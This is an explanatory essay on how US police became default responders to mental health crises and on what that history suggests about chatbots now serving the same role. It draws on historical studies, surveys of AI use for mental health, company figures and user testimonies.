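# Chatbots as first responders to human crises: what police history and crisis-response reform show

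## What a crisis response involves, and how police came to provide it

A crisis is a state of acute distress in which a person may soon come to serious harm or cannot cope without help. Someone who intends to take their own life is in crisis, and so is someone in psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), someone with an abusive partner, and someone who has just lost their home. People in crisis turn to whoever answers, which in the United States has very often meant the police. The police took on this work with little training, and cities have spent decades trying to move parts of it elsewhere. Today many people tell a chatbot first. Chatbots came into crisis work much as the police did, by answering at any hour, and the companies behind the best-known ones built them for other purposes. A service that people in crisis reach first because it is available can be called a "default responder",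 whether or not anyone gave it the task or equipped it. The question is what a chatbot should do for a person in crisis, and how far police experience can help answer that.

### Five steps, and who takes them

Suppose a woman calls for help because her brother has not slept for four days and believes that the neighbours are listening to him through the walls. Whoever takes the call has to recognise that this is a crisis and more than a dispute between neighbours. They then have to assess the risk by finding out whether he has thoughts of harming himself or anyone else, has a weapon, or has stopped taking a medicine. Somebody has to calm him, and often his sister too. He then needs to be connected to help that will last beyond the evening, such as a clinic, a hospital or a relative who can stay with him. Passing him from one helper to another is called a handoff. In a cold referral, the first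 helper gives the family a phone number or a link and leaves the rest to them, while in a warm handoff the first helper stays until the next one has taken over. The last step is follow-up, in which somebody checks some days later whether he got to the clinic.

In a crisis, many Americans would call 911, the emergency number. A call-taker at a local centre asks what is happening and where, and a dispatcher sends police, firefighters or an ambulance. The call centre makes a quick first assessment of the problem and the risk, and whoever arrives, often a police officer, must do the rest. *The Police and Mental Health* (Lamb, Weinberger and DeCuir, 2002) points out that officers are legally obliged to answer calls around the clock. In every state, they may also take a person for psychiatric evaluation when they have probable cause to think that a mental condition makes the person dangerous to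 themselves or others. Officers can therefore move a person who does not want to go, which few other first helpers can do.

The usual destination is a hospital emergency department. Doctors there can examine the brother, treat him, and admit or discharge him, but they see only people who come in or are brought in.

The 988 Lifeline, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, has used its three-digit number since 2022. Anyone can call, text or chat online with its counsellors, who listen for signs of danger, ask about them, calm the caller and suggest local services. Some centres call back afterwards. Mobile crisis teams, made up of mental health workers who travel to a person in crisis, can in principle take all five steps on the spot, but they are the hardest to get. According to Human Rights Watch, only 34 states had such services statewide, and only 28 had teams working around the clock. If the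 crisis happens at night in a county without a team, the sister can call 911, contact 988 or drive to the hospital.

She may also have a chatbot open on her phone. A chatbot is a computer program that converses in writing or speech. Current ones run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce a fitting reply. Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many uses, including homework and coding. Companies also design companion chatbots to act as a friend, partner or character.

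Either kind can help with the steps that consist of talk, which include picking up signs of danger in what the user types, asking about risk and answering calmly. It normally has only a rough location for the user, if any, and no information about the room except what the user tells it. It cannot send anyone, so it usually offers only a cold referral. Afterwards it normally waits for the user to write again, and nobody learns whether the user called the number. The sister could describe everything to a chatbot, get sensible advice, and still be alone in the house with her brother.

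### The usual account: the hospitals emptied

Most explanations of how police came to do crisis work begin with the state mental hospitals, which held nearly 600,000 people in 1955. That number fell sharply over the next two decades, a change known as deinstitutionalisation. David Thacher, who studies policing at the University of Michigan, describes the reasons in his 2022 Vital City essay *Ghosts of Deinstitutionalization*. Former patients and journalists had exposed the hospitals as brutal warehouses, and new drugs such as chlorpromazine raised hopes that patients could live outside them if treatment were available where they lived. Many people did well after leaving, but the services meant to support the rest remained limited.

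In *Keeping the Peace*, the psychiatric researcher Linda Teplin (2000) adds two further causes, cuts in federal mental health funding and legal changes that affirmed a mentally ill person's right to live in the community without treatment. The public had limited patience with disturbing behaviour and called the police to "do something". According to Lamb and colleagues, the police became the first and often the only service called to urgent cases, and officers ended up deciding whether a sick person entered the mental health system or the criminal justice system. Figures from the period seem to support this account. Bonovitz and Bonovitz (1981), whose study appears in *Mental Health Risk Factors and Parole Decisions*, found that police encounters related to mental illness had risen by 227% since the 1970s.

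Teplin also had direct evidence of how hospitals turned people away. In 1980 researchers began to watch police at work in a large northern city and to record what they did with people who showed signs of mental disorder. Virtually every officer knew that the local psychiatric hospital required patients to be seriously ill, for example actively delusional or suicidal. Its staff did not welcome alcoholics, people with intellectual disabilities, people whom they considered dangerous, or anyone with a criminal charge pending, however minor. Detoxification centres turned away people who seemed mentally ill, and psychiatric programmes turned away people who drank. Before driving someone to the hospital, officers would therefore often get a witness to sign a complaint, so that they could arrest the person if the hospital refused to admit them. Such people ended up in the criminal justice system,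 which Lamb and colleagues, borrowing a phrase, call the system that "can't say no".

All this explains why police dealt with more crises and why some people in crisis ended up in a cell. But the observations and figures date from after the hospitals had begun to empty, so they cannot show who dealt with crises before that.

### Telephones and radio cars

Thacher concludes that the large police role in mental illness was "already in place by the 1950s", when the hospitals were at their fullest. His article "The invention of urgency", in the journal *Policing and Society*, follows that role from 1900 to 1970, and the criminologist Justin Nix sets out its argument in *How Did Police Become America's Mental Health First Responders?* Early in the twentieth century, officers mostly took patients to hospital on a judge's order, without any emergency. One major study from the mid-1930s found that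 police played this limited part in nearly two-thirds of hospital commitments. Otherwise, officers on patrol came across mentally ill people wandering the streets. Studies from the 1950s onward describe officers entering private homes during a crisis, after a frantic relative or neighbour had telephoned.

Between the two periods, the telephone let people call the police station, and the radio let the station reach officers in their patrol cars. Before then, Nix writes, a person who needed an officer could do little except "run into the street and yell". Gillooly and Thacher (2024), in *How the Public Became the Caller*, reconstruct the change from archives, including field notes that researchers took inside police departments in the 1950s. Fewer than one American household in ten had a telephone in 1900, nearly four in ten had one by the late 1920s, and a solid majority did by 1950. Detroit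 put working radios in its police cars in 1928, and by 1940 practically every city of 100,000 people or more had done the same.

Police leaders wanted radio cars to catch burglars before they got away, but the public also called them for other problems. When the Los Angeles County sheriff tried out radio cars in 1932, consultants logged the first 105 runs. Excluding internal police business, nearly a quarter of the runs concerned disturbances such as loud parties, and others concerned traffic, suspicions and troublesome dogs. Only 20 of the 105 resembled the crimes the system's promoters had in mind, and two led to an arrest. In a survey a few years later, Saint Louis officials said that once people learned how fast a radio car would come, "they come to depend upon the police more than any other organization".

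Nobody had decided that police should respond to crises. The police reformers of the time wanted a narrower job centred on crime, and for a while the officers who answered the phones tried to keep to it by refusing calls. Chicago had similarly restricted the use of its street alarm boxes in 1880 by giving keys only to "respectable citizens". In Detroit in the 1950s, researchers recorded how precinct desk lieutenants handled calls over a total of about three hours, and the lieutenants declined to send a car to half of them. One distressed woman said she was going to kill her husband and wanted officers to remove him. The lieutenant refused because the husband had a right to live in his own home, though a dispatcher today would send a car.

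Refusals became less common as departments moved the phones from the precincts to central offices and staffed them with civilians who only took calls. These call-takers had neither a lieutenant's authority to refuse a call nor his knowledge of the district. Most agencies had this arrangement by about 1970. Its unofficial rule, in Gillooly and Thacher's words, is "When in doubt, send a car out".

The archive behind this history covers police calls of every kind, and the breakdown of the sheriff's log mentions five medical calls but does not single out mental illness. The archive therefore explains how calling the police, and having them come, became a habit. The claim that mental health crises reached the police the same way rests on Thacher's other article. That article partly supports the claim by reporting that studies consistently find about two-thirds of police incidents related to mental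 illness begin with a 911 call.

### What skilled officers did

The sociologist Egon Bittner made the closest study of what officers did once they arrived, publishing his fieldwork with the San Francisco police in 1967. He paid particular attention to officers skilled at what he called "psychiatric first aid", who rarely took anyone to hospital. According to Teplin's summary, police turned to a mental hospital only when a person was causing or might cause serious trouble and they had no alternative.

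The officers used simpler methods. They looked for someone responsible, such as a relative, neighbour, landlord or hotel clerk, to keep an eye on the person. They moved people from places where their behaviour caused trouble to places where it would not. They talked patiently and matter-of-factly until things were quiet. One officer, Raymond Hansen, was so good at this that Bittner thought "it would not be a bad idea to have psychiatrists travel with him".

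These officers carried out four of the five steps. They recognised the problem, judged the danger, calmed the person and handed them over, though to a cousin or a landlord instead of a clinic. They left out follow-up as a matter of policy, since their job was to settle the immediate situation and move on to the next call. "There is no sustained concern for these persons," Bittner wrote. When someone the officers knew came to their attention again, they said that the person was "acting up again". Bittner regarded this distance as part of the official posture of the police, so a kinder or more diligent officer would not have removed it.

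Because Bittner concentrated on skilled officers, the San Francisco study shows what police could do more than what they usually did. In the ordinary patrol work that Teplin's observers watched in 1980, officers informally settled 72% of cases involving mentally disordered people, made an arrest in 16% and started an emergency hospitalisation in 12%. Some informal solutions were ingenious. One woman believed that her neighbours were beaming rays up into her apartment, and an officer regularly responded by promising to go downstairs and tell them to stop.

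The pattern was still there more than thirty years later. *The "Gray Zone" of Police Work During Mental Health Encounters* (Wood, Watson and Fulambarker, 2017) reports on 31 ride-alongs in Chicago in 2013 and 2014, during which observers spent about 120 hours with 53 officers. Most of the situations did not justify an arrest or a forced trip to hospital. One pair of officers regularly dealt with a woman who bothered customers at a McDonald's. They had learned that she calmed down when two or three officers came and grew agitated when more did. They also thought she needed somebody to make sure she had her medication, and they seemed resigned to coming back to move her along.

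On another night a hospital called the police about a man who would not leave its emergency department. He was hungry, had nowhere to sleep, and could not call his caseworker at that hour. The officers told him he could walk to the police station, where a van would take him to a shelter if he wanted, and drove off. One of them told the researcher that they would have driven him themselves if no observer had been in the car. This is a general problem with ride-along evidence, because an observer can change what officers do.

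Wood and colleagues attribute the short-lived solutions to a lack of better options nearby, not to indifference, and the officers' remarks support this. An officer in another district said that a man who lived at a petrol station, shouting and stamping at no one, had fallen "through the cracks" because he would not sign himself into a hospital and was not dangerous enough for anyone to make him go. Even when police do take people to hospitals, it can be unclear what happens to them afterward. Thacher recounts in the Vital City essay that in 2022 reporters asked New York City what had happened to some 1,300 people whom police had removed from the subways and taken to hospitals that year, and the city had no information to give.

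### Why psychiatry did not take the work over

Police sought help from psychiatry early on but got little they could use. Officers found the training interesting but remote from the situations they handled, and a psychologist who designed some of it later conceded that it was "too intellectualized and devoid of significant relevance for patrolmen". The 1954 handbook *How to Recognize and Handle Abnormal People*, which police academies used for decades, drew some of its techniques from mental hospital attendants. It recommended leather cuffs, straitjackets and hot and cold baths, which were of little use to officers responding to calls in people's homes.

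Psychiatrists knew about diagnosis and long-term treatment, and they saw patients by appointment in clinics and offices. Bittner observed that police work has no appointments and runs on an "as soon as I can get to it" basis. A health officer reported in 1962 that few psychiatrists had ever answered an emergency call in a home or on the street, and that some insisted there was "no such thing as a psychiatric emergency". To take over from the police, psychiatrists would have had to work nights in other people's homes, doing work that their profession had not trained them for and did not much respect.

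Police also became crisis responders because they can use force. Bittner argues that people call police to so many kinds of trouble because officers can "overpower resistance to an attempted solution" where the trouble is happening. Hospitals used the police for this too. In the Chicago study, health and social service workers worried that a client might become dangerous were among the most common callers. Lamb and colleagues note that mental health workers who go out without police support may feel ill equipped to deal with someone who is violent or acutely psychotic. This difficulty has persisted even though attitudes have changed since 1962. In *Policing a Neurodiverse World* (2024), Thacher gives two reasons why cities have struggled to divert calls from police to other responders. Many calls that concern mental health do not look like it when they come in, and those that do often involve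 volatile situations that social workers and peer counsellors are reluctant to enter alone.

Barsky, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Case v. Montana and the Future of Behavioral Health Crisis Response* that the US Supreme Court has in recent decades expanded police power over people in crisis while protecting officers from liability when an encounter turns violent. They see the Court's January 2026 decision in *Case v. Montana* as a continuation of that trend, and they want crisis response to move away from the police.

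### How far the two accounts conflict

The deinstitutionalisation account and Thacher's disagree less than they first appear to, but they do conflict on dates. Lamb and colleagues write that the police became frontline workers with deinstitutionalisation. That account is incomplete if officers were already answering calls from frantic relatives while the hospitals were still full. The 1954 handbook gives a little independent support to Thacher, since it came out a year before the hospital population peaked, and a manual on handling mentally ill people would have had few readers if officers had not been meeting them. It does not show that those meetings began with a telephone call.

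The accounts also point to different remedies. If police do crisis work because the hospitals closed, more beds and clinics should relieve them of it. But if they do it because somebody has to come at once, a new clinic that opens at 9 a.m. won't help with a call at 3 a.m. Thacher's account implies that whoever replaces the police must be able to arrive quickly at any hour and know what to do.

There is no real dispute that the work grew. Teplin claims that deinstitutionalisation, funding cuts and new rights for patients made police encounters more likely. That claim and the 227% rise are both evidence of growth, and both are compatible with police already having had the role. Thacher writes in the Vital City essay that police became the first point of contact for many of the people whom deinstitutionalisation had failed. The reading that best fits the evidence is that the telephone and the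 radio car gave police the role, and that the emptying of the hospitals then sent them many more people and left fewer places to take them.

It is harder to say how much each cause contributed to the later increase. Detroit police lieutenants were still refusing calls in the mid-1950s, and the call centre that refuses almost nothing took shape by about 1970, as psychiatric wards were emptying. A rise in recorded police encounters during the 1970s therefore can't show which change caused it. *Right Care, Right Person* (Warrington, Campodonico and Brown, 2026) attributes the police role in Britain to the lack of a mental health emergency service comparable to those for fire, road accidents or physical illness. This resembles Thacher's argument, but Britain also closed its large psychiatric hospitals, so the British case doesn't separate the two causes either.

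### Calls, arrests and deaths

Nobody has a firm figure for how much police work concerns mental health. *Developing Community Co-designed Scenario-Based Training for Police Mental Health Crisis Response* reports estimates from 1% to as much as 30% of calls, a range that is wide partly because police forces classify and report their calls differently. A force that counts only calls labeled as mental health at dispatch will miss a shoplifting report or family argument that turns out to involve psychosis. Wood and colleagues cite a narrower range, 7% to 10%, from American studies published between 1998 and 2011. This is the share of police encounters, including those that officers start themselves, that involve a person affected by mental illness, whether or not that person is in crisis. Though old, it is the better guide to the size of the work for most purposes. One Chicago officer estimated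 that she handled about 30 mental health calls a month, or one or two per shift.

Some of these encounters end in an arrest that a healthier person would have avoided, though researchers disagree about how many. In Teplin's 1980 observations, police arrested 14 of the 30 suspects who showed signs of mental disorder (47%), compared with 28% of the others. A larger observational study by Engel and Silver (2001), which controlled for more factors that affect arrest, found that police were no more likely to arrest suspects with a mental illness, and even seemed less likely to.

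Deaths are easier to count than calls, but the available counts measure different things. Police in the United States killed 1,201 people in 2025, and 116 of those deaths, just under one in ten, followed a report of erratic behaviour or a mental health crisis. James (2026), a lawyer with the National Police Accountability Project, gave these figures in testimony to a Maryland Senate committee. They classify deaths by why police went to the scene, so the 116 would not include a man having a psychotic episode whose neighbour had reported a prowler.

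The other common figure is much higher. A 2018 study that Thacher cites in *Policing a Neurodiverse World* found that the person who died had a serious mental illness in almost one in four fatal police shootings. This figure covers only shootings, and it is based on the person's illness, regardless of why the police were there. It will therefore include some people who were not in crisis at the time. Neither figure measures the share of people killed by police who were in a mental health crisis, which probably lies between the two.

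One in four is much higher than the 7% to 10% of encounters that involve mental illness of any severity. Some of the gap may come from how people collect the data, since a death prompts a search for a diagnosis and a noise complaint does not. Ordinary encounters would have to involve a great deal of undetected illness to explain the whole gap.

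## Who turns to chatbots in a crisis, and why

911 call centres log their calls, so researchers can debate how many concern mental health. Chatbot companies hold the logs of their users' conversations, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to count and publish. Researchers have therefore also surveyed the public, and one group has collected first-hand accounts from people who used a chatbot in a crisis. Company figures are the closest thing to a count of people in crisis, but they don't show who those people are or what they did next. Surveys give a better idea of who uses chatbots for mental health, but most covered low moods and everyday worries rather than crises.

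### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The post gives only percentages, but the technology newsletter Platformer put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time. That would mean roughly 1.2 million people a week with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Adding the two figures would count some people twice, because OpenAI put users in every category they fitted.

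By February 2026 the base had grown to more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the October rates, that would mean about 1.35 million and 630,000 people respectively. But the rates may well have changed since then, and OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users' behaviour changed.

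To find these conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a chat, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and flagged the conversations that matched. Even an accurate search for something rare can produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of every million users were suicidal in a given week. A system that caught 900 of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everybody else would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Its post gives no error rate, so nobody outside the company can correct for the false alarms.

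The count also misses people. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out users who hint at suicide. (OpenAI's other suicide figure, 0.05% of messages, includes hints, which is why the two don't match.) OpenAI was also looking for users who showed signs of distress themselves, so it would probably miss the sister in the earlier example, who asked about her brother's delusions. Yet frantic relatives made many of the calls that brought police into crisis work. The 1.2 million is therefore a rough figure, useful for little more than showing that the number is large. It would still be in the hundreds of thousands if four out of five flags were wrong.

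*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. About 6% sought personal guidance, meaning both information and a view on what to do next. Health and wellness made up 27% of those conversations and relationships 12%. The 6% figure can't be compared with OpenAI's because it covers a broader category, which includes people deciding whether to change jobs as well as people deciding whether to leave a violent partner.

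### How many people ask about their mental health

Surveys produce much larger percentages because their questions are much broader. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled a representative sample of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, and 16% said they had used AI tools in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. Among all adults, 11% had looked up symptoms, 10% had compared treatments, 9% had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion, and 7% had used AI to help them decide whether to seek professional care. KFF did not ask whether respondents were in crisis at the time.

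Use was highest among people who have the most trouble getting care. Thirty per cent of adults without health insurance had asked AI about their mental health, against 14% of those with it. Age explains some of this, since younger adults are more likely both to be uninsured and to use AI this way (28% of those under 30 had, against 8% of those aged 50 and over). But KFF found no insurance gap when it asked about physical health. This is consistent with people using chatbots where human help is hardest to get, though a poll can't prove it.

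More young Americans are turning to chatbots for mental health advice. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 and found that 13.1% had sought advice or help from AI when "sad, angry, or nervous". Much the same team ran another survey in November 2025, and McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, put the share at 19.2%, or about 8.2 million young people. The second questionnaire added "stressed" to the list of feelings, which may account for part of the rise. The rise was also entirely among occasional users. Of those who had asked a chatbot for such advice, 65.5% did so at least monthly in the first survey and 42.8% in the second, which works out at 8.6% and 8.2% of all young people.

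Results from England show how much the wording and the setting matter. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, found that only 2.7% of 24,132 students had used general-purpose AI for "mental health support" in the past year. A teenager who asked ChatGPT how to stop worrying about an exam might well say yes to the American question and no to the English one. The two countries may also differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. As in the United States, use was concentrated in groups with more difficulties, here minority and psychosocially vulnerable students.

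### People with suicidal thoughts

Some surveys tell us more about people in crisis because they ask respondents how distressed they are. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study of adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third of them used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, as did almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

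The most detailed figures come from a survey of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49, conducted in October 2025 and published as *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited from a commercial online panel, whose members are probably keener on technology than most people, and they warn against treating their percentages as national ones. Thirty-five per cent of respondents used AI in a typical week to deal with mental health concerns. Of the 328 who said they had had thoughts of suicide at least sometimes in the past year, at least 120, more than a third, used AI this way every week.

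People with suicidal thoughts were about as likely as other respondents to use AI in this way, after adjustment for age, income, symptoms and other factors, but they were much more likely to use it heavily. Their odds of being heavy users, for example by spending at least an hour a day on it three or four days a week, were 2.4 times as high. Only 99 people in the sample were heavy users, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.9. A single survey also can't show whether suicidal people seek out long conversations or whether long conversations make some people worse. The researchers didn't ask what the conversations were about, so some may have been unrelated to the suicidal thoughts and may have happened months apart from them.

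Most people in this sample did not turn to a chatbot first. Nearly 60% named family among the sources of support they usually turn to, almost as many named friends, and only 19% put general AI tools in their top three. Respondents also rated human professionals well above AI as a source of help, by a similar margin whether they imagined having an unspecified mental health concern or thoughts of suicide. Heavy users rated the two about equally for an unspecified concern, but even they preferred a professional for suicidal thoughts. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study of 58 people with significant depression or anxiety, similarly found that participants would be less willing to turn to a chatbot with suicidal thoughts than to friends and family or to professionals.

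These answers are people's predictions, made while calm, of what they would do in a crisis. Someone who rates therapists highly in a questionnaire may not have one to call, or may not call at two in the morning.

### What people say about the moment itself

The best evidence on why people turn to chatbots in a crisis comes from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2025, the researchers collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used conversational AI during a mental health crisis, and they interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians and the rest mental health advocates. They recruited respondents through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a national charity. Each respondent described one memorable occasion, including what set it off, why they went to AI and what they did afterwards. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT.

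The researchers defined crisis broadly, as an overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal life. Forty per cent of the accounts began with trouble involving another person, such as a death, a partner's infidelity or a family fight. Others began with a worsening mental illness (28%) or a general sense of being overwhelmed (25%). Only four people described being actively suicidal, so the accounts are good evidence about why people in acute distress choose a chatbot but offer little evidence about people in immediate danger.

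Thirty-two percent of respondents, including some who had a regular therapist, said they had no professional or friend available at the time. As one clinician put it, crises "don't just happen during therapists' office hours", and the study cites evidence that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m. Police came to fill this same gap, but it doesn't fully explain why people turn to chatbots. Human crisis lines answer at night too, and one respondent had still gone to ChatGPT because it "took the least amount of effort".

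The other common reasons would apply at any hour. A third of respondents feared that people would judge them, including one who had not come out as gay or transgender to family or friends and lived in what they described as a homophobic area. About a quarter (26%) did not want to be a burden, and one wanted to talk to something that "doesn't have to hold a burden". Often the problem was with the person they would normally have confided in. "It was him I was having problems with, so I turned to AI," wrote a respondent whose only support was a boyfriend. Opening more clinics at night would help people with nobody to call, but it would do much less for those who fear being judged or being a burden.

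Larger surveys of less acute use support both points. Among KFF's respondents who had used AI for any health question, 65% gave quick information or support as a major reason, 36% were more comfortable looking things up privately, and 19% could not afford to see a provider. In Belgium, Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 349 people who used chatbots for mental health support. Of the 73 students among them, 63% cited constant availability, 47% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a real person, and 33% valued anonymity. Nearly all the students used ChatGPT and only one mentioned Character.AI, a companion chatbot, so these students mostly sought support from a product they already used for other things.

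In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, people with no close friend to confide in were no more likely than others to use AI for their mental health, which weakens the case for loneliness as a reason people turn to chatbots.

In the testimonies, 44% of respondents said they had used the chatbot to vent. Others wanted advice (19%), such as how to word a message ending a friendship, or facts (11%). One person with health anxiety, whose heart rate had suddenly hit 200, asked ChatGPT what was going on and when to go to hospital. An advocate who runs a support group for people with obsessive compulsive disorder worried about requests like this, because seeking reassurance can be a compulsion and a chatbot will keep giving reassurance for as long as the user asks.

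### Does the chatbot replace a person?

Researchers have found signs that chatbots keep some people away from human help and lead others to it, but they cannot yet say which is more common.

The figure that looks most like evidence of AI replacing professionals comes from Ueda and colleagues. Among 511 respondents who used AI for their mental health and had at some point seen a professional, 28% said they had seen professionals less often since starting to use AI, 14% said more often, and 57% noticed no change. Half of the heavy users said less often.

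But 118 of the 145 people who reported a decline were no longer in treatment, and people whose therapy ended for ordinary reasons, such as getting better or running out of money, would also answer "less". Among those still seeing a professional, more people reported going more often (26%) than less often (16%). That isn't reassuring either, because this group excludes anyone who dropped their therapist for ChatGPT. The question also went only to people who had already seen a professional. It therefore missed anyone who would have made a first appointment this year but talked to a chatbot instead, which may be the most common way chatbots displace human help.

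Most people seem to use chatbots alongside other help. In the English study, 92% of the students who used AI for support had other support as well, though 63% wanted more than they had. In the second American youth survey, those who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had 1.9 times the odds of using chatbots for it as those who had not. People who need more help presumably look for it in more places. But Heo and colleagues found a more worrying hint in their small sample, that people more willing to take suicidal thoughts to a chatbot were less willing to take them to friends, after adjusting for their general readiness to seek help.

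In the same youth survey, 63% of users had told nobody that they asked chatbots for this kind of advice. Among the Belgian students who had ever been in treatment, 35 of 42 had not told their therapist. A clinician may therefore not know what advice a patient gets from a chatbot every week.

Of the people in KFF's poll who had used AI for their mental health, 42% said they later followed up with a mental health professional. This group had only 234 people, so the margin of error is plus or minus eight percentage points. Many of the 42% may have already planned to see someone, so the figure doesn't show that using a chatbot led them to do so.

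The testimonies give better evidence of cause and effect, because respondents described events in order. After the conversation, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, 22% tried a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, and 16% went to sleep. One respondent wrote that it had been a "life-saving bridge" until they could call their therapist in the morning. Ajmani and colleagues argue from these accounts that chatbots should be designed to prepare people for human contact, for instance by helping them work out whom to call and what to say. The accounts show that people can go from a chatbot to human help, but not how often they do. People who answer a mental health charity's call for testimonies are probably readier than most to seek help, and nobody whose crisis ended in death could respond.

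None of the 53 respondents called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to bed. Few were likely to call anyway, since most were not suicidal and more than half had never tried a helpline. But some had gone to a chatbot specifically to avoid talking to a stranger, which calling a helpline would have required.

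Young people who have had time to think about it tend to want the chatbot to support human care. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops in Australia with 32 people aged 18 to 30 about Mia, a chatbot that the researchers had first built for professionals in youth services. Participants said that it should not replace psychologists or psychiatrists, but thought it could help people find a suitable service, prepare for an appointment or bring up emergency contacts in a crisis. They disagreed somewhat about whether it should tell users when it detected a high risk of suicide or violence. Some feared that telling users would put them off seeking care, while most thought that hiding it would be wrong. The researchers had limited the discussion to people who were already in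 care or looking for it, so the workshops provide little evidence about those who use ChatGPT because they want no contact with a service at all.

### Crises that the figures leave out

Police crisis work has always included people with violent partners, people with nowhere to sleep and people who have overdosed. The figures above barely cover these people. OpenAI's categories are suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The surveys are about mental health, and a woman planning to leave an abusive husband may not think of her question that way. Ajmani and colleagues did not study delusions or substance use. Two in five of their accounts began with trouble between people, but they did not separate abuse from other conflict.

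Chatbots are probably reaching some of these people. Abuse makes it dangerous to confide in someone at home, and many homeless people have a phone but no caseworker to call at night, like the man whom Chicago police left to walk to the station. This is an inference from the reasons people give for using chatbots in other kinds of crisis, and none of these studies measured it.

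## Where the comparison between police and chatbots holds and where it fails

Someone in crisis who opens a chatbot at two in the morning is doing roughly what frantic relatives did when they first telephoned the police. Both services are free and answer at any hour, and neither was designed for crises. Because the police always came, city governments felt less need to build anything better, and because officers had tools meant for fighting crime, people got hurt. This resemblance suggests that chatbots will cause similar problems unless they pass people on to better responders.

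The comparison between police and chatbots is an argument from analogy, in which two things that are alike in some ways are expected to be alike in another. It works only if the features they share produced the outcome in policing, and if nothing particular to chatbots would change that outcome.

### Always open, and by accident

Chatbots are nearly always available. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) points out that ChatGPT is free, works around the clock and has no months-long waiting list. But in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, the editor Hepburn describes typing into an early-2025 version of Claude that she was suicidal and needed help. She got a notice that she had reached her message limit until 1 p.m.

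The claim that police and chatbots both acquired crisis work by accident needs more qualification. Zero Suicides NH's *When a AI Becomes a Counselor* describes AI as becoming a mental health counsellor "by default". Nobody planned the police role either, but the law already covered it when people began phoning the police for help. *The Police and Mental Health* names two common-law principles behind that role: the power to protect the community, and *parens patriae*, the state's duty to protect people with disabilities. No comparable legal tradition gives software companies authority over their users.

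It is also hard to call the way chatbot companies handle crises now accidental. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* describes a March 2026 workshop where AI companies discussed crisis responses with clinicians and people who had been through a crisis. Gillooly and Thacher borrow the political theorist Langdon Winner's phrase "technological somnambulism" to describe how police leaders made decisions about telephones and dispatch without much thought. The phrase may fit the early chatbot companies, but it doesn't fit companies that count how many of their users are suicidal.

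### Does a service that always answers delay a better one?

*Shrinking the Police Footprint* (Thacher, 2022) describes a case in which people could have done more themselves but didn't, because the police came. Pacific Gateway, a for-profit psychiatric hospital in Portland, Oregon, had no security staff and called the police dozens of times a year to manage unruly patients. Most nearby mental health facilities almost never did. About two decades ago, staff called the police twice in one day about the same patient. The second call came after he had walked out of an isolation room with a faulty lock, and an officer shot him dead. Portland's police later adopted a directive specifying which calls from such facilities they would not answer.

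The other case involves store theft rather than mental health. In 2015, two Walmart stores generated nearly one in seven police calls in Paducah, Kentucky. The stores had spent years removing door greeters and cutting staff, and their managers insisted that the stores were entitled to a police presence. After police stopped sending officers to nonviolent thefts under $500, the stores' reported thefts fell by about two-thirds in three months. Some of that drop may be due to staff reporting fewer thefts, since they now had to file the reports themselves.

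Both institutions relied on the police because it was easy and free, although they had the money and the duty to do otherwise. A family with a suicidal son has no staffing budget it could restore instead of calling the police. It is harder to show that the availability of police kept governments from paying for crisis services at night.

England offers a partial test, because police there have begun to withdraw from some health and welfare calls under a policy called Right Care, Right Person. The King's Fund, a health think tank, found that the withdrawal was exposing needs that fell outside the remit of existing services. Ambulance services gave welfare concerns low priority, and charities often lacked both the funding and the equipment to assess anyone. The police had been hiding this gap, and it remained when they stepped back. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Report on ‘Right Care,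 Right Person’ approach shows capacity limitations*, the government's evaluation found that the main barrier to the policy was a shortage of capacity in health and social care. Removing a stopgap exposes the need it was covering, but a replacement still requires funding.

Chatbots could plausibly lead governments and charities to cut human services, but there is very little evidence that they have. Quartz calls chatbots a cheaper substitute for a service that wealthy people can still buy, and the Social Science Research Council describes vendors marketing AI to underfunded helplines as a "silver bullet". The closest case is the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity. In 2023 it closed its helpline soon after the staff had unionised, and it steered people to a chatbot called Tessa, which it then took down after complaints about its dieting advice. This was one charity in a labour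 dispute, and Tessa was a specialised chatbot, unlike ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that people's use of ChatGPT has led a government to cancel a clinic.

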